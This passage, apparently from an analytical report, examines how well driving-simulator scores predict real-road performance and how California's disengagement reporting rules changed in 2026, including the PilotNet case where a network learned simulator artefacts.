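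If all of this holds, the distance a system drives without intervention in the simulator is a fair estimate of the distance it would drive on a real road. If it holds only roughly, the simulator may still rank systems correctly, so that the system with the longer simulated distance also needs less help on a real road. Most of the evidence concerns rankings, and much of it compares one simulator with another rather than with real roads.

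### PilotNet in simulation and on the highway

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes five years of work on the lane-keeping network that Nvidia first presented in 2016. By 2020 the network had switched from producing a steering angle to predicting the path the car should follow, and a separate controller steered along it.

The team tested new versions in the Augmented Resimulator. Like Nvidia's 2016 simulator, it warps video of real drives to approximate the view from the simulated car. Real video includes glare and patched road surfaces that are hard to reproduce with computer graphics. But the team could test only on roads and at times of day that it had recorded, and the simulated car had to stay close to the recorded path.

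The main measure was the mean distance between failures (MDBF), but "failure" was defined differently in the two settings. In the resimulator, it meant that a wheel touched the edge of the lane, while on the road it meant that a human had to take control to avoid a dangerous situation. A safety driver might not intervene when a wheel brushes the line beside an empty lane, but the resimulator counts this as a failure. The resimulator also checks only the lane edges, so it has no equivalent of a takeover because of another car.

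An early version of PilotNet averaged about 10 km between interventions in the centre lane of New Jersey's Garden State Parkway. According to Bojarski and colleagues, the best version in 2020 used one camera and no maps, radar or lidar, and could steer on highways for an average of about 500 km before a human had to take over. The measure covered only divided highways and left out the places where they split or merge.

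On one trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, the car needed one highway intervention in about 1,300 km, partly at night and in heavy rain. If interventions came at a constant rate of one per 500 km, about 27 percent of such trips would have one or none. The trip is therefore consistent with the claimed average but can't confirm it.

At least one improvement in simulation carried over to real roads. The network's input images were so coarse that a full moon would have been two pixels wide, and the car sometimes swerved just before an exit. A new image format kept more detail in the distance and raised the simulated MDBF by about 50 percent. On the road, the car then drove smoothly past highway splits. This confirms that the change fixed a real fault, but it does not show that the distance between takeovers on real roads also rose by half.

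### How a better simulated score made the driving worse

For some time, versions of PilotNet that did better in the resimulator also did better on the road, so the team treated the simulated score as reliable. In mid-2019, the simulated MDBF kept rising as the team added training data and adjusted the network, but the car's driving on the road became less stable.

The first clue came when some recordings of lane changes were mistakenly included in the simulated tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane copied those lane changes perfectly, so they were evidently following the human driver's path instead of the lane.

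The warped images revealed the path the human had driven. The resimulator treats the world as flat, so it distorts anything upright, such as a utility pole. The distortion grows as the simulated car gets further from the recorded path. The team had warped its training images in the same way, to teach the network to recover from mistakes, and had paired each image with a path back to where the human had driven. The network could therefore learn to steer towards the least distortion.

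Following the distortion worked well in the resimulator but badly on a real road, where there is none. The team saw the same behaviour with artificial images of a flat world, and concluded that networks can detect pixel-level traces that people can't see. Looking real to a person is therefore a weak test of whether simulated images are good enough.

The team kept choosing changes that raised the simulated distance, and some of those changes unintentionally made the network rely more on the distortion. An earlier match between simulator and road results therefore gives only limited assurance that the two will still match once developers select versions by their simulated score.

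To detect the problem, the team drove the same stretch of the parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A sound network should take the same position in the lane in both resimulations. They calculated how far it followed the human instead:

score = ½ × |(L − M) ÷ H<sub>L</sub> + (R − M) ÷ H<sub>R</sub>| × 100%

L and R are the network's average distances from the lane centre with the left and right recordings, M is the mean of L and R, and H<sub>L</sub> and H<sub>R</sub> are the human driver's distances. Distances to the left are positive and distances to the right are negative. If the human drove 1 metre to either side and the network shifted half a metre in the same direction each time, the score is 50 percent. The score measures how much the network relies on the distortion, not how well it drives, so a network that always drives 0.3 metres too far left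 scores zero.

Networks trained on human paths and tuned for a long simulated distance often scored above 50 percent. The team corrected this by training the network to follow the centre of the lane, which people had marked in the recordings. Because human drivers wander around the centre, typically by about 20 cm, the network could no longer reliably infer the right answer from the distortion. Scores fell below 5 percent, and Bojarski and colleagues report that the retrained networks drove very well on the road.

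### Simulated traffic

PilotNet's simulated tests measured only lane-keeping, so the behavior of other road users mattered little. A test of complete driving must specify how other cars move. These cars can either repeat their recorded movements or react to the tested car according to a rule.

Replayed cars behave like real ones except that they don't react to the tested car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* explains how this can make both aggressive and timid programs look better than they are. A program that cuts in narrowly may go unpenalized because the other car continues as recorded, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve and cause a new conflict. A very cautious program gets credit for keeping its distance, although in reactive traffic it might never find a gap and could block the road.

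Replay can also make driving look more dangerous than it is. Drivers able to react might have braked in time to avoid some of the rear-end collisions that Hiratsuka and colleagues recorded after adding emergency braking to their AlpaSim program.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, tested whether the choice between replayed and reactive traffic affects comparisons between driving programs. In their benchmark, a program receives real sensor data and plans a path for the next four seconds. The benchmark then calculates what would happen if the program kept to that path and everyone else moved as recorded. They compared its scores with closed-loop results from nuPlan, a simulator that offers both kinds of traffic. Switching nuPlan from replayed to reactive traffic hardly changed how well the two sets of scores agreed, possibly because both kinds were about equally difficult.

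These comparisons give some reassurance about rankings, but they don't show that either kind of traffic is realistic. nuPlan's reactive cars only follow the middle of their lane and adjust their speed by a standard formula. They don't gesture to a safety driver to settle who goes first, as the two cyclists did in San Diego. A distance between faults measured in such traffic could be longer or shorter than it would be on a real street, and these comparisons can't show which.

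### Routes and rare events

The same driving program can score very differently depending on the scenes used to test it. Dauner and colleagues tested a trivial program that keeps the car's speed and direction constant. It scored 79 percent on an ordinary collection of recorded drives, where human drivers scored 91, because much of everyday driving consists of waiting or going straight. After the team removed the easy scenes and those with faulty data, the program scored 22 percent and the humans 95.

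The same applies to distance between faults, which depends on how often each kind of situation comes up:

faults per km = sum over all situations of (occurrences per km × share in which the car fails)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that car A fails in one of every 100 cut-ins by other cars and one of every 10 roadworks, while car B fails in one of every 50 cut-ins and one of every 50 roadworks. The simulator stages both situations equally often, but on the road cut-ins are common and roadworks are rare.

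| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins per 100 km | 10 | 20 |
| Roadworks per 100 km | 10 | 1 |
| Car A, distance between faults | 91 km | 333 km |
| Car B, distance between faults | 250 km | 238 km |

Car B looks almost three times as good in the simulator but needs help more often on the road. This can happen even if the simulated images and traffic are accurate. A developer who knows how common each situation is on the intended roads can correct for it, but only for situations that the simulator contains.

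Nvidia tuned PilotNet for a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, using recordings of the course made in rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it could no longer stay in its lane after workers changed the fences and banners around the course. A simulation built from the rainy recordings would have missed both problems. New recordings and quick retraining solved them.

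### Faults that a simulator doesn't log

CARLA and similar simulators log events such as collisions and lane departures. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella examined how much bad driving such a log can omit. They collected 126 measures that researchers had used to judge human drivers and kept 26 that they could calculate in a simple simulator with a single car driving around a track.

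In a test of which of these measures match human judgement, 63 people with driving licences rated short clips of a neural network driving. Across the 96 clips analysed, the average distance from the lane centre had the strongest correlation with the ratings (−0.64), followed by the number of line crossings (−0.54), the greatest distance from the lane centre (−0.47) and the number of crashes (−0.46). The raters therefore penalised sloppy driving as well as failures, though they agreed with one another only moderately.

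The researchers then damaged two driving networks, for example by altering some of their weights, to create 100 degraded versions. Of these, 39 crashed or crossed a line in the simulator. The other 61 did neither, so a log of those events would have shown no failures for them. This proportion doesn't apply to driving programs in general, because the researchers had adjusted some of the damage to avoid crashes.

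They used one network and its 28 remaining degraded versions to set a limit for each measure, then tested these limits on the other network and its 33. An alarm went off whenever a measure exceeded its limit on a section of the track. These are four of the results:

| Number of measures | Degraded versions detected | False alarms with the undamaged network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 33 | none |
| 2, looser limits | 16 of 33 | none |
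| 2, tighter limits | 33 of 33 | 2 of 28 sections |
| 7 | 24 of 33 | none |

The two measures, variation in braking and greatest distance from the lane centre, detected every degraded version of the network. That rate overstates how well they distinguish degraded versions from the undamaged network. A version counted as detected if it set off an alarm on even one section, and the undamaged network set off alarms on two. The seven measures give stronger evidence, because they detected 73 percent of the degraded versions without a false alarm.

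Jahangirova and colleagues didn't ask their raters when they would have taken over, so the study can't be used to estimate how many interventions a braking pattern would lead to. But a safety driver who feels rough braking or sees the car wander may well take over before it crosses a line. The distance between crashes or line crossings in a simulator would then be longer than the distance between interventions.

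Scores that measure driving quality in one simulator may also fail to do so in another. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) raises this possibility for the comfort score in Bench2Drive, the set of short CARLA routes. Comfort checks of this type limit quantities such as acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), so a stuck car would pass them all.

### How well rankings agree

In the cheapest kind of test, called offline or open-loop, the program processes a recording without driving, and researchers measure how far its steering or planned path differs from the human driver's. In 2018, according to Jahangirova and colleagues, Codevilla and three co-authors, all of whom had worked on CARLA, found that programs with similar offline errors could differ substantially in how well they drove.

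*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used more of CARLA's towns and more measures of driving than earlier studies, and found even weaker correlations between offline metrics and driving performance. It attributes this to programs failing in rare or difficult moments, which an average error hides. Giving more weight to errors made when the program was uncertain improved the correlation in CARLA by 13 percent, and the researchers also tested this measure on a small-scale physical platform.

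NAVSIM instead scores the consequences of a planned path. A path scores zero if the car leaves the drivable area or is at fault in a collision with another road user. Otherwise the score depends on progress, comfort and the safety margin to other vehicles.

Dauner and colleagues compared this score with closed-loop driving in nuPlan for 151 planning programs (37 rule-based and 114 learned) in 396 scenes. It agreed with the closed-loop results better than a score based on distance from the human's path did. Both scores agreed better with the closed-loop results when the drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as expected if small errors build up over time. The programs received exact information about their surroundings, so the comparison doesn't test whether simulated camera images are good enough.

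*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a study from Bosch, compares published NAVSIM scores with driving scores from Bench2Drive. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the other reversed.

| Offline measure | Programs | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Total NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
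| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Safety margin | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 |

A perfect result for the last measure would be −1, because a smaller distance is better. The seven results printed in the paper actually give about −0.14, but with so few programs, neither value can be distinguished from zero.

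The total score put 25 of the 28 pairs of programs in the same order as the closed-loop test. One program, SafeDrive, was in two of the three misordered pairs. It was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions and ranked third in NAVSIM, but only fifth in Bench2Drive. The paper attributes this to cautious driving, which has little effect on the score over four seconds but can make a car miss a green light and eventually run out of time. The collision-avoidance score may also have been a poor predictor of closed-loop results because all eight programs scored between 97.8 and 99.5 percent.

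These correlations come from only eight programs, which differed in their cameras and training data as well as their planning methods. The same program's driving score can also change by about five points when a Bench2Drive test is repeated, which is enough to reverse the order of some programs ranked next to each other.

AlpaSim results vary in a similar way. Hiratsuka and colleagues ran one program twice in the same 150 scenes on different graphics hardware, and it scored 0.499 and 0.534. A design change they tested raised the average score by 0.038, about as much as the gap between those two runs, and the uncertainty range for the change included zero. Such results can't be used to predict which of two programs will do better on a road, because they don't yet reliably separate the programs in the simulator.

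Agreement between simulators is also only indirect evidence that their results carry over to real roads. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator that generates its images with a neural network, and reports that the simulator ranks driving programs in the same order as NuRec, Nvidia's method for reconstructing recorded scenes. The paper presents this as direct evidence that the new simulator represents the real world faithfully. But that conclusion depends on NuRec's accuracy, and two simulators from one company could share a weakness.

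*DREAM* (2026) compared simulated and real performance directly, but for robot arms. Three control programs performed two tasks on a real robot and in a simulated reconstruction of its workspace. The programs ranked in the same order in both settings on each task, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. With only three programs, a random ranking would also be correct on a given task one time in six.

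### From a ranking to a distance

In *DREAM*, the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than the real ones, although the ranking was correct. A gap of this size can greatly change the estimated distance between failures. If a car completed 90 percent of its one-kilometre routes in a simulator and 97 percent on the road, it would fail about every 10 km in the simulator and every 33 km on the road.

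Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, did compare simulated driving with real driving, using real drives and reconstructions of the same scenes. Their method, developed at Nvidia, doesn't assume that the simulated values are correct. It uses the simulator only to adjust for the chance that the real drives were unusually easy or hard:

estimate = real average + β × (simulated average over extra scenes − simulated average over the scenes driven for real)

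The factor β reflects how strongly the real and simulated results are correlated. If the extra scenes are harder in the simulator than the ones the car really drove, the estimate becomes more pessimistic. A constant error in the simulator doesn't affect the estimate, because it cancels out in the subtraction.

With 138 real drives through intersections and 781 extra simulated ones, the method lowered the estimate of the average closest distance to another vehicle by 9 percent and the variance of that estimate by 83 percent. Without the simulator, the team would have needed 807 real drives to be equally precise. For 75 real drives on curvy roads, the variance fell by 70 percent.

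The gain depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With n real drives and k extra simulated ones, the variance falls by this share:

reduction = ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)

For closest distance at intersections, the correlation (ρ) was 0.995. With a correlation of 0.5, the same number of drives would have cut the variance by only about 21 percent. When the team tried the method on a walking robot, the raw correlation was 0.07 and the simulator barely helped.

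The high correlations in driving are encouraging evidence that reconstructed scenes can reproduce real behaviour, but they cover only the closest distance to another vehicle and the position in the lane. The same driving program produced the real and simulated results, and it probably stayed near its recorded path, where the reconstructed images are most accurate. A new program might take a different path, so the correlation could be lower for the comparison a developer cares about most.

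Luo and colleagues also point out that their method estimates averages and assumes a representative sample of scenes. Applying it to interventions would require enough real interventions to measure the correlation. That is feasible for a car that needs help every few kilometres, but much harder for one that needs it every few thousand.

### What a tenfold gain can show

Suppose the simulated distance between faults rises from 50 to 500 km. If the scenes and the scoring rule stayed the same, and both figures are based on enough faults to be reliable, the car now commits 90 percent fewer faults per kilometer of the kinds this simulator can produce and detect. The benefit on real roads depends on how many real interventions come from such faults.

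Let q be the share of road interventions that come from faults the simulator reproduces, and g the simulated gain. If the improvement carries over completely for those faults and everything else stays the same, then:

gain on the road = 1 ÷ (1 − q + q ÷ g)

| Share of interventions the simulator reproduces | Road gain from a tenfold simulated gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
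| 99% | 9.2 times |

Even this is optimistic, because Nvidia's gains in simulation in 2019 came with worse driving on the road. The developer can reasonably conclude that the new version deserves a road test. If earlier versions ranked the same way in the simulator and on the road, and a check finds no sign that the new one exploits the simulator's flaws, it will probably need less help than the old one, but this evidence would not support the tenfold figure.

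To measure the gain on the road, the engineers must test both versions on the same roads, with the same safety driver and the same rule for counting interventions. If the average distance between interventions rose from 40 to 90 km, the real gain would be 2.25 times. According to the formula, the simulator would then reproduce only about 62 percent of the faults that caused the old version's interventions. Even a perfect simulated score could not have raised the road distance above about 104 km, so the engineers would learn more from studying the remaining interventions than from improving the simulated score.

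## What counts as an intervention on public roads

A team can count interventions by the same rule for two versions of its own car, but this is much harder across companies, because each has its own safety drivers, roads and record-keeping. California tried to impose a common rule in 2014 by requiring companies with testing permits to report disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In 2020, Claims Journal called the published figures a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. The state abolished the requirement in April 2026.

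### California's old definition

California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode for one of three reasons:

- Someone or something detects a failure of the autonomous technology.
- The safe operation of the vehicle "requires" the safety driver to switch off autonomous mode and take manual control immediately.
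- In a driverless vehicle, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires the deactivation.

An event counted as a disengagement only if autonomous mode was deactivated for one of these reasons. If a car ran a red light and the safety driver did nothing, the event did not count, because autonomous mode stayed on. A driver taking over to park for lunch did not count either, because nothing had failed and nobody was in danger.

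If a safety driver takes over out of courtesy, to let a delivery van out of a side street, the company need not report it, because the car has not failed and safety doesn't require the takeover. The same applies to a planned test that ends when the driver switches the system off at an agreed point. But if engineers unplug a sensor to see whether the car detects the fault, and it does, that counts as a detected failure, because the definition makes no exception for failures that testers cause.

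The most difficult case is a takeover that later proves unnecessary. Suppose a driver sees a cyclist wobble and takes over. Afterwards the company runs a counterfactual replay, a simulation of what would have happened without the takeover, and finds that the car would have braked in time. The company can leave the takeover out if "requires" refers to what would really have happened, but must report it if the word refers to what a careful driver could reasonably believe at the time. The regulation doesn't specify which meaning applies. Wayve's claim that its car would have handled the van doors in London raises the same question.

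Suppose a driverless car stops behind a parked lorry and a remote assistant gives it permission to cross the centre line. This is not a disengagement, however long the car blocks the road, because autonomous mode stays on throughout.

### Did the rule cover every deactivation?

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old requirement much more broadly than Waymo did in 2020. It says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". By that description, the courtesy takeover and the planned end of a test would both count.

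The wording supports Waymo, because the conditions about failure and safety would serve no purpose if companies had to report every deactivation. In its February 2026 press release, the California DMV also defined disengagements more narrowly than every deactivation, describing them as takeovers "due to a technology failure or other concern".

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, used the narrow reading from its first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. It said its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but it reported only 341 disengagements. Under the DMV's later account of the rule, it should have reported many times more.

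The department may have been describing the reports it received rather than the rule. Some companies reported precautionary takeovers, such as when a safety driver thought the car was too close to a lane boundary. If the department was describing the reports, the data included routine events partly because companies applied the definition differently and the state let them. The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures that each company decides for itself what a disengagement is.

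### The last published reports

The last reports cover 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles. Consumer Watchdog published these figures from the state's data:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

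These three companies drove about half of the test miles. The total leaves out much other driving. According to the California DMV, companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulators, or tests of systems below Level 3. They also did not have to report disengagements while driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for a commercial service. The reports therefore left out Waymo's paid driverless rides and the Level 2 system that Tesla sells to car owners.

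Leaving out commercial driving could make progress look like decline. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) noted that Waymo's average had risen from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000 in a year. By 2020 it was almost 30,000. In 2025 it was 19,234, which meant about 56 percent more disengagements per mile than in 2020. In the meantime, the company had begun to carry paying passengers without a safety driver. One possible explanation is that the driving its cars already did well moved to the deployment permit, leaving the reports to cover new software and unfamiliar areas, though the averages alone can't confirm this.

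These figures support the DMV's warning against comparing companies. Zoox appears to have driven more than three times as far between disengagements as Waymo. At Waymo's rate, Zoox would have had 63 disengagements instead of the 20 it reported. Leaving out 43 takeovers that Waymo would have reported, fewer than one a week, would explain the whole difference. There is no evidence that Zoox did this, but a small difference in how the two companies read "requires" would be enough to cause it.

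The gap between Waymo and Nuro is harder to explain by differences in reporting. Nuro reported 244 disengagements but would have matched Waymo's rate with only 8, so the other 236 would have to be events that Waymo would not have reported. Nuro's cars probably needed more help in their tests, though those tests may also have been harder.

The press still ranked the companies every year. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, called Waymo and Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse", with averages of 29,944.69 and 28,520.34 miles between disengagements. These averages were less precise than the two decimal places imply, because Waymo's was based on 21 disengagements and Cruise's on 27. Two more for Waymo that year would have reversed their order.

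Even writers who distrusted the figures used them to rank companies. A Robohub post called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things, but still concluded that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability, and described Apple's as "absolutely ridiculous".

Apple's figure of about 1.1 miles per disengagement depended heavily on what it counted as a disengagement. For the first part of that year, Apple reported practically every takeover. From July 2018 it reported only those it considered important, and there were 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles. Better driving alone is very unlikely to explain a change of that size, though the cars may have improved over the summer.

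### Why California dropped the reports

The DMV originally planned to collect disengagement data more often. According to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*, its draft rules of April 2025 would have made the reports monthly and added reports on system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking.

Companies objected that disengagements, system failures and stuck vehicles all capture similar situations, in which the system stops driving, and that disengagements have the weakest connection with safety because drivers often take over for routine reasons. The department accepted this argument and published a revised draft in December 2025. It explained in California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that system failures would replace disengagements, partly so that companies would not have to report routine events. It adopted the final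 rules on 28 April 2026, as it announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The DMV concluded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". This is a fair criticism of the company averages, which mixed dangerous mistakes with precautions and differed between companies. But the argument depends partly on the claim that the rule covered any deactivation, when its wording excluded most routine takeovers. The DMV could have kept the reports and made them more useful by enforcing its definition, or by asking companies to label each takeover as a failure, a precaution or a routine event.

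### The new measures

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new testing rules, replaces the annual disengagement report with several monthly ones. The four that matter most here are:

| Measure | What the company reports | Type of testing |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | Each time a safety driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably | With a safety driver |
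| Vehicle immobilisation | Each time a vehicle stops in an active travel lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless |
| Hard-braking event | Each time the system slows the vehicle by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Both |
| Miles travelled | The miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode, listed separately for each permit | Both |

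Companies must also send the state the federal reports they file on crashes in California. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must pass that notice on to the department.

#### System failures

The full legal name of the first measure is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a term from SAE International's standard. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the road and the like, but not choosing the destination. Such a failure is a malfunction in the driving system or another part of the vehicle that prevents the system from doing this work reliably on a sustained basis.

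A broken sensor clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a bad decision by a working system does. Suppose every component works, but the software wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop, and the safety driver brakes just in time. This was a disengagement under the old rule because safety required the takeover, but under the new rule the answer depends on whether a wrong prediction is a "malfunction".

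The text partly supports both answers. "Malfunction" usually suggests that something has broken, and a system can make one wrong prediction and still drive reliably on a sustained basis. But the definition includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and companies can report causes such as software issues, construction and the actions of other road users. The DMV also intended the measure to capture safety-critical events. Wrong predictions were among the main reasons for takeovers in San Diego, so excluding them could remove a large share of the most informative cases.

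The choice of counting rule can greatly change the result. In a hypothetical example, a company's cars had 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles. The system malfunctioned in 20 of them, and a working system made a dangerous mistake in 15. Another 40 were precautions that proved unnecessary, and the remaining 25 were routine.

| Rule | Takeovers counted | Miles per counted takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Any deactivation (the DMV's account of the old rule) | 100 | 1,000 |
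| Old wording, relying on the driver's judgement | 75 | 1,333 |
| Old wording, only where the danger was real | 35 | 2,857 |
| New rule, if dangerous mistakes are malfunctions | 35 | 2,857 |
| New rule, if they are not | 20 | 5,000 |

The same driving produces averages from 1,000 to 5,000 miles between interventions, depending on the counting rule. A company that moved from the first rule to the last could report a fivefold improvement without changing its software or its safety drivers.

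The new rule requires companies to report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened, a point the old rule left open. They can no longer leave out a takeover after a sensor failure because a replay shows that the car would have missed a cyclist. But they still decide whether there was a failure, and they might use a replay in which the car handles the situation as evidence that there wasn't one.

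#### Immobilisations

The rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate from a distance. The definition of an immobilisation requires someone to retrieve or drive the vehicle, so a car that moves off after advice from a remote assistant does not count as one.

For each immobilisation, the reporting form requires the company to state how the vehicle left the lane, and one of the options is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". But the definition seems to exclude events in which advice from an assistant is enough to get the car moving. Companies could therefore disagree about whether to report such cases, much as they did about disengagements.

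The form covers how many minutes the vehicle stood still, whether it blocked a fire or police station or interfered with an emergency, and whether it stopped on rail tracks. It also covers whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck within 50 metres of one another at the same time. An analyst can use these answers to distinguish a brief stop on an empty street from a blocked ambulance, which wasn't possible with the old averages.

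The definition of an immobilisation covers only stops in active travel lanes. If engineers program a car to pull over to the kerb when it cannot continue, its immobilisations will fall, even if it needs rescuing just as often. This helps other road users, because a car at the kerb is less of an obstacle, but the lower count would reflect better stopping places rather than an ability to drive further without help.

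#### Hard braking

At a steady 5 m/s², a car takes 0.6 seconds to lose 3 m/s, so the thresholds describe brief, hard braking. The department restricted the reports to roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (about 56 km/h) because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there, and because it wanted to avoid counting harmless manoeuvres.

Hard braking is correct when a car brakes for a child, but it is a fault when there is nothing to brake for. Companies must therefore report what the system identified as the reason for braking, with "no recognized object" as one option. This should help identify the kind of false alarm that injured safety drivers in 2025, though the reports will not include false alarms on slower streets.

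The speed limit also makes it hard to calculate a fair rate. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. The first drives 20,000 of them on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph and has 40 hard-braking events. The second drives 80,000 on such roads and has 80 events. The first company looks better over all miles, with 2,500 miles per event compared with 1,250, but it is worse over the miles on which an event could count, with 500 compared with 1,000. The mileage reports give totals for each vehicle but don't separate fast roads from slow ones, so comparing companies by the public figures could rank them in the wrong order.

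The measure also depends on the safety driver, because it counts only braking by the system. A driver who takes over early can prevent a hard-braking event from being counted, so a company with cautious drivers may report fewer events than one whose drivers wait to see what the car will do.

#### The hard cases under the new rules

The next table applies the old and new rules to the earlier examples and adds a driverless car that needs a remote driver.

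| Event | Old wording | DMV's account of the old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy takeover | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Planned end of a test | Not counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Takeover that a replay shows was needless | Unclear | Counted | Counted only if the system had failed |
| Remote hint to a stopped driverless car | Not counted | Not counted | Probably not counted |
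| Remote driver moves a stuck driverless car out of its lane | Counted if safety required it | Counted | Counted |

### When the new reporting began

The rules took effect on 28 April 2026, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a notice from a testing and certification company. The reporting duties for the four measures begin 120 days later, which would be 26 August 2026. The California DMV had added a delay to the draft in January, explaining in *DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period* (2026) that companies needed time to set up their reporting.

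September 2026 is therefore the first full month under the new system. Companies have until 15 October to report that month's failures, immobilisations and miles, so there is not yet enough data to judge how they interpret the definitions.

California also seems to have required neither the old takeover reports nor the new ones for the almost nine months from December 2025 to late August 2026, though companies still had to report crashes. The last disengagement reports end on 30 November 2025, and the state abolished the next ones before they were due on 1 January 2027. Anyone who wants to know how often safety drivers took over in the months before a company removed them may have to rely on what that company chooses to publish.

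The rules may also change again. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed to take legal action and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### What California gained and lost

The new data are more detailed and arrive sooner. A report of a system failure must include the date, the time and the coordinates to four decimal places, which locate it to within about 10 metres. The old rule required only the type of road, such as a freeway or a street, and the results came out once a year. With the new reports, an analyst could find a junction where several companies' cars fail, much as the San Diego team did with its own map.

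The new system should also cover more driving. The proposal the California DMV summarised in February extended reporting of immobilisations and miles to commercial deployment, though hard-braking reports were to apply only to testing. If the system works as described, the public could compare how often driverless taxis get stuck with how far they drive, which the disengagement reports never allowed.

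Some of these changes answer complaints from San Francisco. The city's transport planning agency pointed out in *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) that the first draft asked applicants for their collisions over the past 12 months but for their total miles under the whole permit. A company with 6 collisions in the past year and 600,000 miles driven over three years could claim 100,000 miles per collision. If it had driven only 200,000 of those miles in the past year, the correct figure would be about 33,000. Monthly reports of both events and miles make it possible to match the two periods.

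SFCTA also wanted the state to keep disengagement rates, alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilisations, and to set standards for each. Its comments show that a public body with direct experience of the cars considered disengagement rates worth having. They are not an objection to the repeal, because SFCTA submitted them in June 2025, when the draft still included disengagement reports.

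SFCTA also argued that companies should report the same events during testing and deployment, because otherwise nobody can follow a company's safety from one stage to the next. Under the final testing rules, companies report system failures while a safety driver is present and immobilisations once the driver has gone. These are different events, so a company's record effectively starts again just when continuity would be most useful. The agency asked for mileage by area, road type and time of day as well, which would have solved the problem with braking rates.

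The most serious loss is the old rule's second requirement, to report takeovers needed for safety. Unless regulators read "malfunction" broadly, a company need not report a takeover in which the safety driver prevented a crash after a bad driving decision by the system. These cases best show what might happen without the driver. A crash would still appear in the crash reports, but a near miss would go unreported unless the car happened to brake hard by itself.

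The old reports also included whether the system, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger started each disengagement. Researchers used this to study how often drivers took over on their own initiative. The new list of details for a system failure omits this information. It also omits the vehicle's identification number, which the lists for immobilisations and hard braking include. Without that number, nobody can compare a car's failures with its mileage over time, as one of the earlier studies of the Californian data did with disengagements.

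It is also uncertain how much of the data the public will see. SFCTA asked the state to publish everything it receives. The reporting sections of the new rules require companies to send the data to the department but don't mention publication. The old regulation didn't mention it either, but the department published the reports anyway and may well do so again.

### Remote help that nobody counts

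The number of reported interventions can change even when the cars' safety has not. Remote assistance is the clearest example, because California has never required companies to report how often their cars request it.

Driverless cars can need frequent help from remote staff. In November 2023, after one of Cruise's driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, The New York Times reported that the company's staff assisted its vehicles every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Three years earlier, the company had reported 28,520 miles per disengagement in its tests with safety drivers. Both figures can be accurate because they count different events, but the disengagement figure doesn't show how much human help the later driverless service needed.

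A car that stops and asks whether it may pass a lorry is probably safer than one that guesses, so a request for help isn't necessarily a sign of danger. The number of requests still helps in judging how independent the car is, how many staff a fleet needs, and what would happen if the mobile network failed. Assistants can also make mistakes, so more requests mean more chances of a wrong answer.

The new rules require a company to give the state a safety case, which is a structured argument for safety. It must describe what triggers a request from a driverless car, how quickly staff respond, and the average and longest delays in the connection. The monthly reports for testing don't include the number of requests.

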